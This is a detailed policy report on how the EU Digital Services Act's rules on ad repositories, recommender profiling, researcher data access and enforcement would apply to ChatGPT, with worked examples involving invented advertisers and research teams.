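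Only people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see advertisements. OpenAI says in its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, that it shows none in temporary chats or to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. People on the free plan can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages and the loss of some tools, such as image generation.

An advertisement appears below ChatGPT's answer as a labelled card with the advertiser's name, a headline, a short text and an image. OpenAI is also testing advertisements shown while ChatGPT generates a picture. OpenAI says that a separate system chooses the advertisements and that they do not influence the answers.

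Under its *Europe privacy policy*, OpenAI selects "generic" advertisements in ChatGPT based on the current chat, the user's location, the time of day and the type of device. Personalised advertisements, which were not yet available in the EU in October 2026, would also use past chats and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. OpenAI says it will ask for consent first.

If several advertisements suit a conversation, OpenAI holds a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", according to its introduction for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*. It does not publish the formula, but a common version multiplies each bid by a relevance score. Suppose a shoe shop bids €4 per click with a relevance score of 0.5, and a running app bids €3 with a score of 0.8. The app wins by 2.4 to 2.0 despite its lower bid. It pays only what it needed to match the shop, which is 2.0 ÷ 0.8, or €2.50 per click.

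Advertisers can influence relevance with "context hints", short phrases about when an advertisement might be useful. In *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads*, OpenAI gives the example "cushioned everyday running shoes for beginners training for their first 5K". Advertisers can attach up to 2,000 hints to each ad group, a set of advertisements on one theme.

OpenAI treats hints separately from the settings that determine who can see a campaign. Its developer page *Targeting* lists location, platform (the website or a phone app) and "custom audiences", meaning customer lists that an advertiser uploads. *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* tells advertisers to avoid custom audiences in European campaigns while personalised advertising is unavailable in Europe.

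OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November, exclude advertisements from conversations about a user's sensitive health condition, grief, serious money trouble or political campaigning. Advertisements may still appear when such a subject is only mentioned in passing. The policy matters because the DSA's ban on advertising based on profiling with sensitive data applies only to platforms. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, has asked whether existing EU rules can stop advertisers from exploiting sensitive information that people share with AI, according to MLex's *OpenAI ads’ use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026).

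### What the repository must contain

According to Recital 95, the repositories are meant to help regulators and researchers study risks such as illegal advertisements, manipulative techniques and disinformation. The left column of the table follows the text of the article in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 39 DSA*, and the right column is an invented entry for a shoe company.

| Required information | Invented entry |
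|---|---|
| Content, including the product or brand and the subject matter | "Sonnleit Easy" walking shoes, with the headline, text and image; footwear |
| On whose behalf OpenAI shows it | Sonnleit Schuhe GmbH, Salzburg |
| Who paid, if someone else | Agentur Blauwiese, an advertising agency |
| Period | 11 January to 28 February 2027 |
| Whether it was meant for particular groups of users, and the main parameters for including or excluding them | Yes. Included: Austria and Germany, phone apps only. Excluded: Vienna. Context hint, if it counts: "walking shoes for people over 60 with sore knees" |
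| Commercial posts by users of a very large platform | Does not apply to a search engine |
| Total number of people reached and, where applicable, the number in each EU country for the targeted groups | 412,000 in total: 96,000 in Austria and 316,000 in Germany |

OpenAI must keep an entry while the advertisement runs and for one year after it last appears, so this one would stay until 28 February 2028. People must be able to combine search criteria, for example to find every footwear advertisement in Austria that excluded Vienna. OpenAI must also provide an application programming interface (API), which lets researchers' software retrieve entries in bulk. The repository may not contain personal data about the people who saw or could have seen an advertisement.

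Some of this will require new work, because OpenAI's reports to advertisers count impressions and clicks, whereas Article 39 requires the number of people reached. If one person sees the shoe advertisement five times, that counts as five impressions but only one person. OpenAI also shows advertisements to people who have not logged in, so it will probably count some of them twice.

Advertisers can also upload a product catalogue and let OpenAI build advertisements from it. Because Article 39 requires the name of the product, one entry for the whole catalogue would not be enough if users saw advertisements for 300 different shoes.

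The article has no explicit rule for campaigns from before the duties begin. An advertisement that is still running on 31 December clearly belongs in the repository, with its original start date. OpenAI could reasonably leave out advertisements that ended before then, so many from the first four months in Europe may never appear in the repository.

The repository also has a gap for advertisements that OpenAI removes because they are allegedly illegal or break its rules. For these, it must omit the content, the advertiser and the payer, and give the reasons for the removal instead. This avoids republishing a fraudulent offer, but it also hides which company was behind it. Researchers could count removed scams but would struggle to trace a repeat offender.

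### Whether OpenAI must publish context hints

Olaizola Rosenblat expects a disagreement over whether OpenAI must disclose context hints. OpenAI must disclose targeting parameters only if the advertisement was meant for "particular groups of recipients". It might argue that hints describe conversations, not people, and can therefore stay private. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the hints published for each advertisement, because they would show whether a company can ask for its advertisement to appear when someone describes health symptoms or a personal conflict.

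The wording of Article 39 gives OpenAI a serious argument. A conversation is not a recipient, and the article's last item is written for groups whose members a company can count. OpenAI can count the people in Austria who saw the shoe advertisement, but it cannot reliably count those over 60 with sore knees. Article 26, which binds only platforms, is broader because it covers the main parameters that determine who sees an advertisement, even if the advertiser had no group in mind.

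OpenAI's current instructions also support this reading. OpenAI tells advertisers that hints are not "targeting rules" and do not guarantee delivery to particular audiences. An advertiser that wants to reach customers in California should use the location setting instead.

However, the test in Article 39 is whether the advertisement "was intended" for a group, so it does not matter that a hint cannot guarantee delivery. OpenAI's documents describe hints as a way to reach certain people. Its technical reference for advertisers, *Ad Groups*, defines them as "Free-form audience or placement hints". The current help page suggests describing "who it helps", and a version from July 2026, *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT*, recommended separate groups of advertisements for "meaningfully different audiences".

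PPC Land reports that the trade body IAB Europe, in its guidelines on DSA transparency, also counts contextual advertising without personalisation among the targeting parameters. Those guidelines are not law, but they make it harder to claim that choosing an advertisement by its context is not targeting.

The better reading of Article 39 is that disclosure depends on whether a hint describes people or a product. "Walking shoes for people over 60 with sore knees" names a group that the advertiser intends to reach, so OpenAI should have to disclose it. "Lightweight trail running shoes for rocky terrain", another of OpenAI's examples, describes a product, and Article 39 probably does not cover it. OpenAI should also have to disclose "Beginners training for their first 5K", because it describes the runner.

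Sorting up to 2,000 hints per group in this way would take a lot of work and would leave OpenAI to decide the doubtful cases. OpenAI could more simply publish them all, with those that contributed most to delivery at the top, although the law requires only the "main" parameters. It should treat the "negative phrases" that let some advertisers keep their advertisements away from certain conversations the same way, because Article 39 expressly covers exclusion.

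Published hints would still show only what an advertiser asked for. An advertisement with a hint about sore knees may not have appeared in a conversation about sore knees, for example because OpenAI's placement rules blocked it. Researchers would need delivery data to check where it appeared.

Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to settle the matter through guidelines. Article 39 allows the Commission to issue guidelines on the "structure, organisation and functionalities" of repositories after consulting the European Board for Digital Services, vetted researchers and the public. The Commission could use them to recommend a separate field for context hints, but not to add a duty that is missing from the article, so OpenAI could still ask a court to decide.

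If OpenAI allows custom audiences in Europe, the dispute will matter less for them, because a list of existing customers is plainly a group of people. OpenAI would have to disclose that an advertiser had included or excluded such a list, but not the names on it.

### Whether OpenAI has opened a repository

OpenAI is not known to have opened a public repository by 6 December 2026, and it does not have to until the duties begin. Its list of help articles for advertisers, *ChatGPT Ads*, did not mention one in late October, and neither did the change log in *Overview*, its guide to the existing advertising API. Advertisers use that API to manage their own campaigns, so it does not provide the public access that Article 39 requires.

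Google and Microsoft have had to run advertising repositories for their search engines since 2023. Google's Ads Transparency Center and Microsoft's Ad Library are both open to anyone. OpenAI can copy much of their basic design, but traditional search advertisements have no exact equivalent of a free-form context hint. OpenAI has good reason to get the details right, because the Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for a defective repository.

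OpenAI would be unlikely to persuade a court to suspend the advertising repository duty by arguing that it exposes trade secrets. *Advertising Transparency Under the EU Digital Services Act* (Prescott, 2026) examines three companies that tried. Amazon lost, and the Court of Justice noted that advertising provided only 7% of its revenue. WebGroup, which runs the adult site XVideos, depends entirely on advertising, but it lost too, because it gave no financial figures to show that the repository threatened its survival.

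Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, argued that activists would use the repository to identify and harass its advertisers. The court refused to consider the argument because Aylo had raised it too late. When WebGroup made a similar argument in time, the court called the risk speculative and said it could consider only harm to WebGroup itself. It also saw no problem if some advertisers moved to smaller sites, since the law deliberately places stricter duties on large ones.

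These decisions make a challenge to the whole repository look weak. But they were decisions on temporary relief, and none concerned how precisely a company must describe its targeting, so OpenAI could still contest a demand for context hints.

### Whether choosing sources is recommending

Article 38 applies only if ChatGPT uses a recommender system. The Digital Services Act defines this as an automated system that suggests specific information to users or prioritises it, "including as a result of a search", or that otherwise determines the "relative order or prominence" of what users see.

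When ChatGPT searches the web, it selects pages, decides which to use and links to some of them. Olaizola Rosenblat points out that because the result is one written answer, the system's priorities are less obvious than in a ranked list. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe ChatGPT as a system that "selects, ranks, and cites sources".

ChatGPT's links fit the definition of a recommender system most clearly. If ChatGPT answers a question about a pension reform with links to two of the fifty newspapers that covered the reform, it has suggested specific information. The pages it reads but does not cite also shape which facts the user sees first, but they are less visible. An answer written from training alone is hardest to fit into the definition, because ChatGPT does not select from existing items to produce it.

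Article 38 expressly names very large search engines, and that part of the article would have no effect if search engines could not have recommender systems. This weighs against an objection OpenAI could raise, that the definition of a recommender system refers to systems "used by an online platform" and ChatGPT is a search engine.

The article requires an option for "each" recommender system, so OpenAI has to consider features other than web search. Its European privacy policy says it may also use personal data to suggest topics that could interest a user. These suggestions fit the definition of a recommender system more clearly than a written answer does.

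### Whether memory is profiling

Article 38 uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers, for example, evaluating a person's health, interests, economic situation, behaviour or location. ChatGPT's memory lets it use saved facts and earlier conversations in new answers. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that this should count as profiling.

That is right for much of what memory does, but perhaps not all of it. Suppose two people ask ChatGPT how to invest €5,000. One mentioned large debts three months ago, so ChatGPT cites a debt advice service instead of a guide to shares. It has used personal data to assess that person's finances. The other has only asked ChatGPT always to answer in French, so it looks for French pages. Here it is following an instruction and has evaluated very little about them.

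Users cannot easily tell these cases apart, and OpenAI may not be able to either. The safest option without profiling would therefore ignore memory altogether when ChatGPT selects sources. It could still follow a simple setting such as the language of the answer.

### Whether switching memory off is enough

OpenAI already lets people turn memory off or open a temporary chat, which neither uses memory nor adds to it. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks these controls could satisfy Article 38. They remove the clearest form of profiling, but two practical requirements could cause problems.

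The first concerns where people find the option. Recital 94 says it should be "directly accessible" from the place where the recommendations appear, so a switch inside the settings menu is a poor fit. A temporary chat is easier to reach, but it does not stay in the user's chat history. Someone who wants sources selected without profiling for a long research project would therefore have to give up saved chats, an unrelated feature.

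The other requirement concerns how OpenAI presents the choice. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued guidelines for public consultation on how the DSA and the GDPR fit together. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the EDPB advises very large platforms to present the options with and without profiling equally when someone first uses the service. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, reports that companies should not nudge people towards profiling or start it before they opt in. Companies also should not collect data for later profiling while the option without profiling is active.

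That last point could affect ChatGPT's memory switch. Suppose a user turns memory off in March and on again in April. If ChatGPT then uses conversations from the time in between to choose sources, OpenAI has kept material for profiling from a period when the user had declined profiling. OpenAI could avoid this by permanently excluding those conversations from memory.

SCL's *EDPB adopts guidelines on interaction between the DSA and the GDPR* notes that the DSA's own regulators and the courts, not the EDPB, have the final say on interpreting the DSA. But the EDPB's advice matters here because Article 38 takes its central term from the GDPR.

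### What a single conversation reveals

Even without memory, a user may reveal their job, health worries, location, political views and mood within one conversation. Olaizola Rosenblat is therefore unsure how Article 38 would work for a chatbot. OpenAI calls an advertisement generic if it depends on the current chat and personalised if it depends on earlier ones. The GDPR's definition of profiling does not make this distinction, and it does not require a company to store data for any length of time or to combine data from several visits.

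The deciding factor is how ChatGPT uses the information. If a nurse with back pain asks for exercises suited to nurses with back pain, ChatGPT has to use those details to answer, which is hardly an evaluation of the nurse. A traditional search engine would use the words in the search box in the same way.

Suppose a man complains about immigration and taxes, then asks for a neutral explanation of a new housing law. If ChatGPT infers that he is conservative and therefore cites newspapers he would probably agree with, it has evaluated his political views to choose its sources. That looks like profiling, even in a temporary chat with memory off.

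OpenAI could have ChatGPT use the earlier messages to understand a question but not to choose the sources. Given a follow-up such as "What about the second one?", ChatGPT would work out from those messages that "the second one" means the housing law, then search for "housing law explanation" without adding anything about the man. Ignoring the whole conversation would not be a sensible remedy, because ChatGPT could no longer understand such a follow-up.

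OpenAI or its auditor could test whether this works:

1. Start some temporary chats with conservative remarks and others with left-wing remarks.
2. Ask the same neutral question in all of them, many times, and record the sources that ChatGPT cites.
3. Compare the overlap in sources between the two groups with the overlap within each group.

ChatGPT's answers vary even between chats with the same opening, so a difference in sources would not by itself show that the political remarks had an effect. If two chats with the same opening shared 60% of their sources on average, and two chats with different openings shared only 35%, the remarks would probably be influencing the selection. If the two percentages were similar, that would suggest the remarks had no influence, at least for that question.

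Google Search has a simpler option for users. When Google has personalised a page of results, it can show a link that repeats the search without personalisation, so people can compare the two lists. OpenAI could put a similar button below ChatGPT's answers. The button would be directly accessible, let users keep their chat history, and show them whether ChatGPT had chosen different sources because of who they seemed to be.

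## How regulators and researchers get access to data

Article 40 of the DSA gives three groups access to OpenAI's data. Regulators can demand data and explanations of algorithms, researchers approved by a Digital Services Coordinator can receive non-public data, and a wider group of researchers can collect publicly accessible data. Access is fairly simple for social networks because, as Olaizola Rosenblat notes, most of their posts are static and public. ChatGPT's conversations, by contrast, are private and often sensitive, and it writes each answer for one user.

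### The three routes

The table follows the text of the article in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*.

| | Regulators | Vetted researchers | Wider group of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs of Article 40 | 1–3 | 4–11 | 12 |
| What they can get | Data needed to check compliance, and explanations of algorithms | Non-public data | Data publicly accessible in the service's interface |
| Purpose | Supervision under the DSA | Research on systemic risks and on the measures against them | Research on systemic risks |
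| Who asks OpenAI | The Commission or Coimisiún na Meán | Coimisiún na Meán, for the researchers | The researchers themselves |
| Time limit | A reasonable period set in the request | A reasonable period set in the request | "Without undue delay" |

Regulators have the broadest access. If they ask, OpenAI must explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithms. The Commission could ask what determines whether ChatGPT searches the web, what instructions guide its choice of sources, and which tests OpenAI ran before changing those instructions. OpenAI would find it much harder to explain why the model wrote a particular sentence, because nobody can yet fully trace how a large language model produces one. On such questions, the Commission would learn more from test results than from an explanation.

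Regulators may use the data only to check compliance, and they must take account of the need to protect trade secrets and personal data. But OpenAI can use the formal procedure for asking to change a request only when the data is for vetted researchers, so it cannot use that procedure to delay the Commission.

The wider group includes researchers at non-profit organisations. Researchers in this group don't need a regulator's approval, but they must be independent from commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it. On a strict reading of the Act, they may study only the risks, so a study of whether OpenAI's safety measures work would have to use the vetted route.

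### How a vetted request works

Researchers at a Polish university might want to know which news sites ChatGPT cites when people in Poland ask about politics, and how often people open the links. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for requesting this data.

The researchers would start with OpenAI's data catalogue. Every company in the tier must publish one, describing what data it holds, how the data is structured and how it proposes to give access. Researchers can also request data that isn't in the catalogue, so if it omits clicks on links, the Polish team can still ask for them.

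The catalogue could also give an early clue to what is in OpenAI's risk assessment, which may not be published until spring 2028. Under Recital 8 of the regulation, the catalogue should include data related to the risks the company has identified. If OpenAI listed data on emotional reliance, for example, readers could infer that the assessment covers that risk.

The team then applies through an EU website, the DSA Data Access Portal. It must show that:

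- each member belongs to a research organisation;
- each member is independent from commercial interests;
- the application discloses who funds the research;
- the team can keep the data secure and confidential;
- the data and the period requested are necessary and proportionate;
- the research concerns systemic risks or the measures against them;
- the team will publish its results free of charge.

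A campaign group may qualify as a research organisation if it conducts scientific research mainly to support its public interest mission, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025). Journalists and independent researchers who are not affiliated with a research organisation can use only the route for public data. Applicants must show that they are independent of commercial interests, not just disclose them. A university group that OpenAI partly funds could therefore have trouble qualifying, even if it discloses the funding.

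The team must apply separately for each service, so it would need two applications to compare ChatGPT with Google Search. The team can apply to the Polish coordinator, which gives an initial assessment, or directly to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which makes the final decision either way. The Irish regulator prefers the first route because it expects many applications. It was already responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in 2025, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025).

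If Coimisiún na Meán approves the team, it sends OpenAI a "reasoned request" stating what data to provide, how, and by when. It also publishes a summary on the portal, so other researchers can see what kinds of request succeed.

### How OpenAI can object

OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes to the request. It can argue only that it does not have access to the data, or that sharing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose.

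Under Recital 21 of the regulation, commercial interests are a reason to change how researchers get access, for example by adding security conditions. They do not automatically justify a refusal. If OpenAI said that Polish click figures would reveal the value of its deals with publishers, Coimisiún na Meán could let the team analyse the figures on a secure system and publish only percentages.

If OpenAI disagrees with the decision on its objection, it can ask for mediation and must pay for it. Coimisiún na Meán may decline to take part, and its decision stands if the two sides fail to agree.

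| Step | Maximum time |
|---|---|
| Coimisiún na Meán decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| OpenAI asks for changes | 15 days |
| Coimisiún na Meán decides on the changes | 15 days |
| OpenAI asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

These periods add up to nearly eight months. If the Polish team applied on 4 January 2027, it could expect a decision around the end of April, and a full dispute could last until about the end of August. This route will therefore probably produce no data on ChatGPT before France's presidential election in the spring.

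Neither ground for changes covers an argument that the researchers are not entitled to any data. According to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a company that believes this may have to challenge the request itself under Ireland's Broadcasting Act, which sets tight time limits. This could matter for ChatGPT because the scope of its designation is disputed. If researchers asked for data on conversations without any web search, OpenAI might argue that the designation does not cover those conversations. An Irish court could then be the first to rule on that question.

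### How researchers receive the data

Coimisiún na Meán decides how researchers get access. OpenAI could send less sensitive data directly to researchers. For more sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure processing environment, a system where researchers can analyse data but cannot take it away. OpenAI or another company can run this system.

The operator must give each researcher a personal login, keep records of who used the system and provide enough computing power. If OpenAI ran the system, it might learn from those records what researchers were investigating before they published a critical study. An independent operator would reduce that risk.

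OpenAI must also supply the documents that researchers need to understand the data, such as explanations of each field and records of changes. It may not restrict researchers' use of standard analysis software or require them to delete data unless the request includes those conditions.

Researchers cannot share the data with colleagues outside the application or with journal reviewers, or reuse it in a second project. These limits protect users, but they prevent reviewers from rerunning the analysis. Coimisiún na Meán can end access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions.

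### Experience since October 2025

The data access route for vetted researchers opened on 29 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, researchers had filed 49 applications across the EU, most of them for data from social networks, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some concerned AI features. A Commission official acknowledged in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) that no researcher had yet received any data, but said national regulators were getting closer to granting access after a difficult start.

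Germany's coordinator received eight applications in 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Activity report 2025* (2026). Applicants withdrew six because they chose the easier route for public data. Another applicant withdrew an application and submitted a changed version, which the coordinator forwarded to the regulator responsible for the platform on 29 December. The six withdrawals suggest that many applicants did not need non-public data or did not think it was worth the extra work. PPC Land mentions these withdrawals without giving the reason, but they are not evidence that the coordinator turned researchers away.

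*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) gives the best account of a rejected application. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer asked for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch coordinator as soon as the portal opened, and Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application in February 2026. It found that the team had not met five of the seven conditions, including those on independence, data security and the need for the data.

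The team even failed to prove that its members worked at universities, because it had submitted documents in the wrong language. Coimisiún na Meán accepts only English or Irish, as its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* now warns. The Polish researchers would therefore have to translate their employment records, even if they applied in Warsaw.

Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application is a legal procedure and needs much more proof than a request for research funding. They accept some of the blame because they applied before the regulators published detailed guidance. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Small organisations without such staff will find the conditions much harder to meet.

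### AlgorithmWatch's request about Google's AI summaries

One of the first applications concerned Google's AI Overviews, a product similar to ChatGPT search. AlgorithmWatch sent it to the German coordinator in October 2025. The organization wanted data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary, according to its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*.

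AlgorithmWatch also found that outsiders could not easily explain changes in Google's AI Overviews. Google had said it would not show them for news or politics, but in September 2025 the group easily obtained some about the German government, including several that wrongly named Olaf Scholz as the current chancellor. Political summaries later became rarer, but AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether Google was responding to the group's complaint or had changed the system for another reason. Google's internal change records could show the reason.

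AlgorithmWatch was still waiting for data for this study in May 2026, when nobody in the EU had yet received any through vetted-researcher access. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the group is already using this access, but its own page describes only a request.

On 17 February 2024, when the data access route should have opened, AlgorithmWatch asked for data to study chatbots ahead of that year's European Parliament elections. The detailed rules came into force 20 months later, after the vote.

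A similar study of ChatGPT would need figures on how often it cites news sites and how often people open the links. Ideally, it would also include the results of OpenAI's tests of different ways to show those links.

### What researchers could request from OpenAI

Article 40 does not define "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies exploit this by treating data as a fixed set of anonymised totals, which suits some kinds of research but not the close reading of individual texts. The European Commission's list of examples is much broader and includes what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, advertising prices, tests of new features and records of changes to moderation systems.

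Applied to ChatGPT, researchers could ask for the following:

| Data | What it could show | Main objection | A possible form of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of searches by topic, country and language | What Europeans use ChatGPT search for | Small groups could identify people | Totals, without very small numbers |
| Websites cited, and clicks on links | Whether a few publishers get most of the attention | Trade secrets about deals and ranking | Totals for each website and country |
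| Refusal rates by topic and language | Whether ChatGPT withholds lawful information | They could point to weak safeguards | Rates for broad topics |
| Results of internal tests | Whether a safety measure worked | Methods of getting around safeguards; unreleased products | Secure environment |
| Records of changes to the model and its instructions | Which update changed the answers | Trade secrets | Secure environment |
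| Topics of conversations beside which advertisements appeared | Whether advertisers reached people in sensitive situations | Privacy; advertisers' confidential data | Totals by topic |
| Full conversations | How harm develops over many messages | Privacy | A small sample with identifying details removed, in a secure environment |

**Cited websites** are the easiest to justify. Users can already see the links in their own answers, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that they are secret, and a list of newspapers with totals contains no information about individual readers. OpenAI's agreements with publishers may contain trade secrets, but the Polish team could do most of its work without them.

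**Refusal rates** are harder to provide because OpenAI would first have to define a refusal. ChatGPT may decline outright, answer only part of a question or change the subject. If OpenAI does not record refusals, it could object that the data does not exist. It would then have to suggest a substitute, such as the results of a fixed set of test questions in Polish.

**Internal test results** could be the most valuable data because outsiders cannot run the same experiments on ChatGPT's users. The European Commission's list explicitly includes A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. For example, if OpenAI had tested a warning on medical answers, the test might show whether the warning led more people to open an official source.

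Sharing the test material raises a security concern if it includes prompts that still get around ChatGPT's safeguards. But OpenAI could withhold those prompts from most studies and still provide their success rate. Researchers who needed the exact wording could read it in a secure environment.

### Privacy limits on conversations

User privacy is not one of OpenAI's two grounds for changing a request, although OpenAI could argue that private chats are "confidential information". Coimisiún na Meán must instead check the privacy safeguards before it approves the researchers, and it can consult the data protection authorities.

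According to Recital 30 of the data access regulation, OpenAI has a legal basis under the GDPR for sharing personal data that a request requires, including sensitive data such as health information. The researchers need their own legal basis and would almost certainly have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data they would use.

Removing names would not make most long conversations anonymous. A user might mention a rare illness, an employer and a small town in separate messages that together identify one person. Conversations also contain details about relatives, colleagues and patients who may never have used ChatGPT and cannot object.

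Even totals can identify people in small countries. If ChatGPT search were equally popular across the EU, its 185.6 million users would include about 34 million people in Germany and 235,000 in Malta. A question that one user in 100,000 asked would come from about 340 people in Germany but only two in Malta. Leaving out numbers that small would protect those two people, but it would also hide problems in languages with fewer speakers.

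The EU has already faced part of this problem with Google. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on competition in digital markets, Google must share anonymised search data with rivals, including AI chatbots that offer search. The European Commission set out the detailed measures on 16 July 2026 (*Alphabet specification proceedings*). Google had criticised an earlier version for "dangerously ineffective privacy protections" (Crofts, 2026, *Google says privacy at risk in EU ‘overreach’*).

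One way to anonymise searches is to remove those that too few people made. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* explains that the Commission moved from this method to one based on the length of a search and the names or other specific items in it. The article calls this an improvement but says weaknesses remain. Neither method would suit ChatGPT well, because its users often write long, personal messages that nobody else has written in the same words. A filter strict enough to protect them could remove most of the text.

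Google's privacy objection is weaker against access under the DSA, because vetted researchers are not competitors and can work in a secure environment. For example, they could use software there to sort conversations by topic and export only the totals. They would still need to read a small sample of conversations to check the software's accuracy.

OpenAI should not start keeping more conversations just because researchers might want them later. Collecting less personal data can itself help reduce systemic risks, according to the final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). Some evidence, such as temporary chats that OpenAI has deleted, will therefore be unavailable to researchers.

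Researchers studying emotional reliance or delusions may get better data from volunteers. ChatGPT users can download their own history and give it to a university, so the researchers don't need to make a request under Article 40. But volunteers may differ from the people most at risk, and the researchers would still have to remove details about anyone else in the conversations.

### What is public on a chatbot

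The third route covers data that is "publicly accessible" in OpenAI's online interface. On a social network, this mainly means public posts. In October 2025, for example, AlgorithmWatch and other groups asked several platforms for a daily overview of the most viral posts in each EU country. ChatGPT has no viral posts, and very little of what its users write is public.

The catalogue of custom GPTs is the clearest example of public data on ChatGPT, since any registered user can search it. Shared conversations are less clearly public, because a user who sends a link to a friend may not expect researchers to collect the conversation. Researchers should at least leave out personal details, even if the law treats the page as public.

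The most important data are ChatGPT's answers, which are arguably publicly accessible under Article 40(12). The article expressly covers very large search engines, and it would be of little use for them if it did not cover their results. OpenAI could argue that an answer is not publicly accessible because it is created only on request and only the person who asked sees it, but a Google results page also appears only after someone searches.

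The better reading is that an answer is public if anyone could get it by asking the same question in a new chat, and that answers other people received in their own conversations remain private. On this reading, the Polish team could ask ChatGPT political questions and record the sources without being vetted, but it would need vetted access to learn which sources real users saw and opened.

### Whether researchers may question ChatGPT automatically

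Useful tests need many answers. If researchers asked 100 election questions four times in each of the EU's 24 official languages, they would collect 9,600 answers. Collecting them by hand would take 160 hours at one minute each, so the researchers would want to use software.

OpenAI's terms of use in 2025 banned users from automatically extracting data or output from its services. If the current terms keep that ban and make no exception for research, a team that runs automated tests through the ordinary website risks losing its account.

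Article 40(12) should take priority over such a ban for researchers who meet its conditions, because a company cannot use its own terms to escape a legal duty. Recital 98 of the DSA supports this by stating that companies should not prevent eligible researchers from using publicly accessible data. The Commission has acted against X, whose terms banned researchers from automatically collecting public posts. But that case concerned existing posts, so OpenAI could argue that Article 40(12) does not require it to generate thousands of new answers, each using its computing power.

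OpenAI also sells access to its models through a developer interface designed for automated use. This is convenient for researchers but does not reproduce ChatGPT, because the web search, hidden instructions, memory and advertisements may all differ. OpenAI has itself dismissed a study for testing a model available only to developers. The cost could also exclude smaller research groups. Goanta and Iamnitchi list X's high fees for data among the ways platforms have made research harder.

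A research interface that returned the same answers, links and advertisements as the live product would solve most of these problems. OpenAI could limit the number of questions per day to control costs and block attempts to find new ways around its safeguards. Researchers could use accounts with no personal history, so the results would contain no private conversations.

This route has no detailed procedure, unlike the vetted one. Researchers apply to OpenAI, which makes the first decision, and Coimisiún na Meán cannot submit the request for them. If OpenAI refuses or takes too long, researchers can complain to a regulator or go to court, and the European Commission can enforce OpenAI's duty to give access.

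## How the Commission investigates and what it can fine

If OpenAI breaks its new duties, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has so far fined three companies under the DSA: the social network X and the online shops Temu and AliExpress. It imposed these fines 19 to 28 months after opening each case, and the law sets no deadline for closing a case.

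### How a case begins

Articles 65 to 82, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV* reproduces, set out the procedure. The Commission can start an investigation on its own initiative. Any EU country's coordinator can also ask it to look into a suspected breach, as Italy's did over Google's AI summaries.

The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens a formal case, and it usually begins with a request for information. OpenAI can ignore a simple request without penalty, but it risks a fine if it gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, it can also fine OpenAI for missing the deadline and charge it for each day of delay. The Commission sent Microsoft a formal request of this kind in May 2024, when the company's first answers about Bing's AI features did not satisfy it.

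The Commission can question other businesses that may know about a breach, such as OpenAI's auditor or the companies that supply ChatGPT with search results. It can interview anyone who agrees, including former employees. It can also order OpenAI to give access to its databases and algorithms, explain them and keep relevant documents. An early order to keep documents could be important in a ChatGPT case because OpenAI may replace a model long before the Commission finishes studying it.

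When the Commission suspects a breach, it can choose whether to open formal proceedings. Opening them is not a finding against the company, but it stops national authorities from pursuing the same conduct. Those authorities must also tell the Commission what they know about it.

The Commission can also inspect a company's premises. Its officials may copy records, seal rooms and ask staff to explain how the algorithms work. If OpenAI resisted an inspection in Ireland, the Irish authorities would have to help the officials, using force if necessary. The Commission has no such help in San Francisco, so it would rely mostly on written requests to get evidence that OpenAI keeps there.

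Once the Commission has opened a formal case, it can order interim measures if users face an urgent risk of serious damage and there appears, at first sight, to be a breach. Suppose ChatGPT gave many French users the wrong date for the second round of the 2027 presidential election. If the Commission already had a case open on election risks, it could order OpenAI to show the official date above such answers until the vote. Otherwise it would first have to open a case, and the two rounds are only two weeks apart.

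### Preliminary findings and commitments

Before the Commission can find a breach, it must send the company preliminary findings, which set out its objections and the remedies it is considering. OpenAI would have at least 14 days to reply and could see the Commission's file, except for internal documents and confidential information. The Commission may base its final decision only on objections that OpenAI has had a chance to answer. The European Board for Digital Services gives its views while OpenAI can reply, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of them.

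A company can avoid a fine by offering commitments that satisfy the Commission. The Commission then makes them binding and closes that part of the case, as it did with TikTok over the rewards in TikTok Lite.

The Commission can accept a company's commitments on some matters and still fine it over others. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission sent AliExpress preliminary findings on illegal products on the same day that it accepted the company's commitments on other matters. That was in June 2025, and the Commission fined AliExpress over the illegal products 13 months later.

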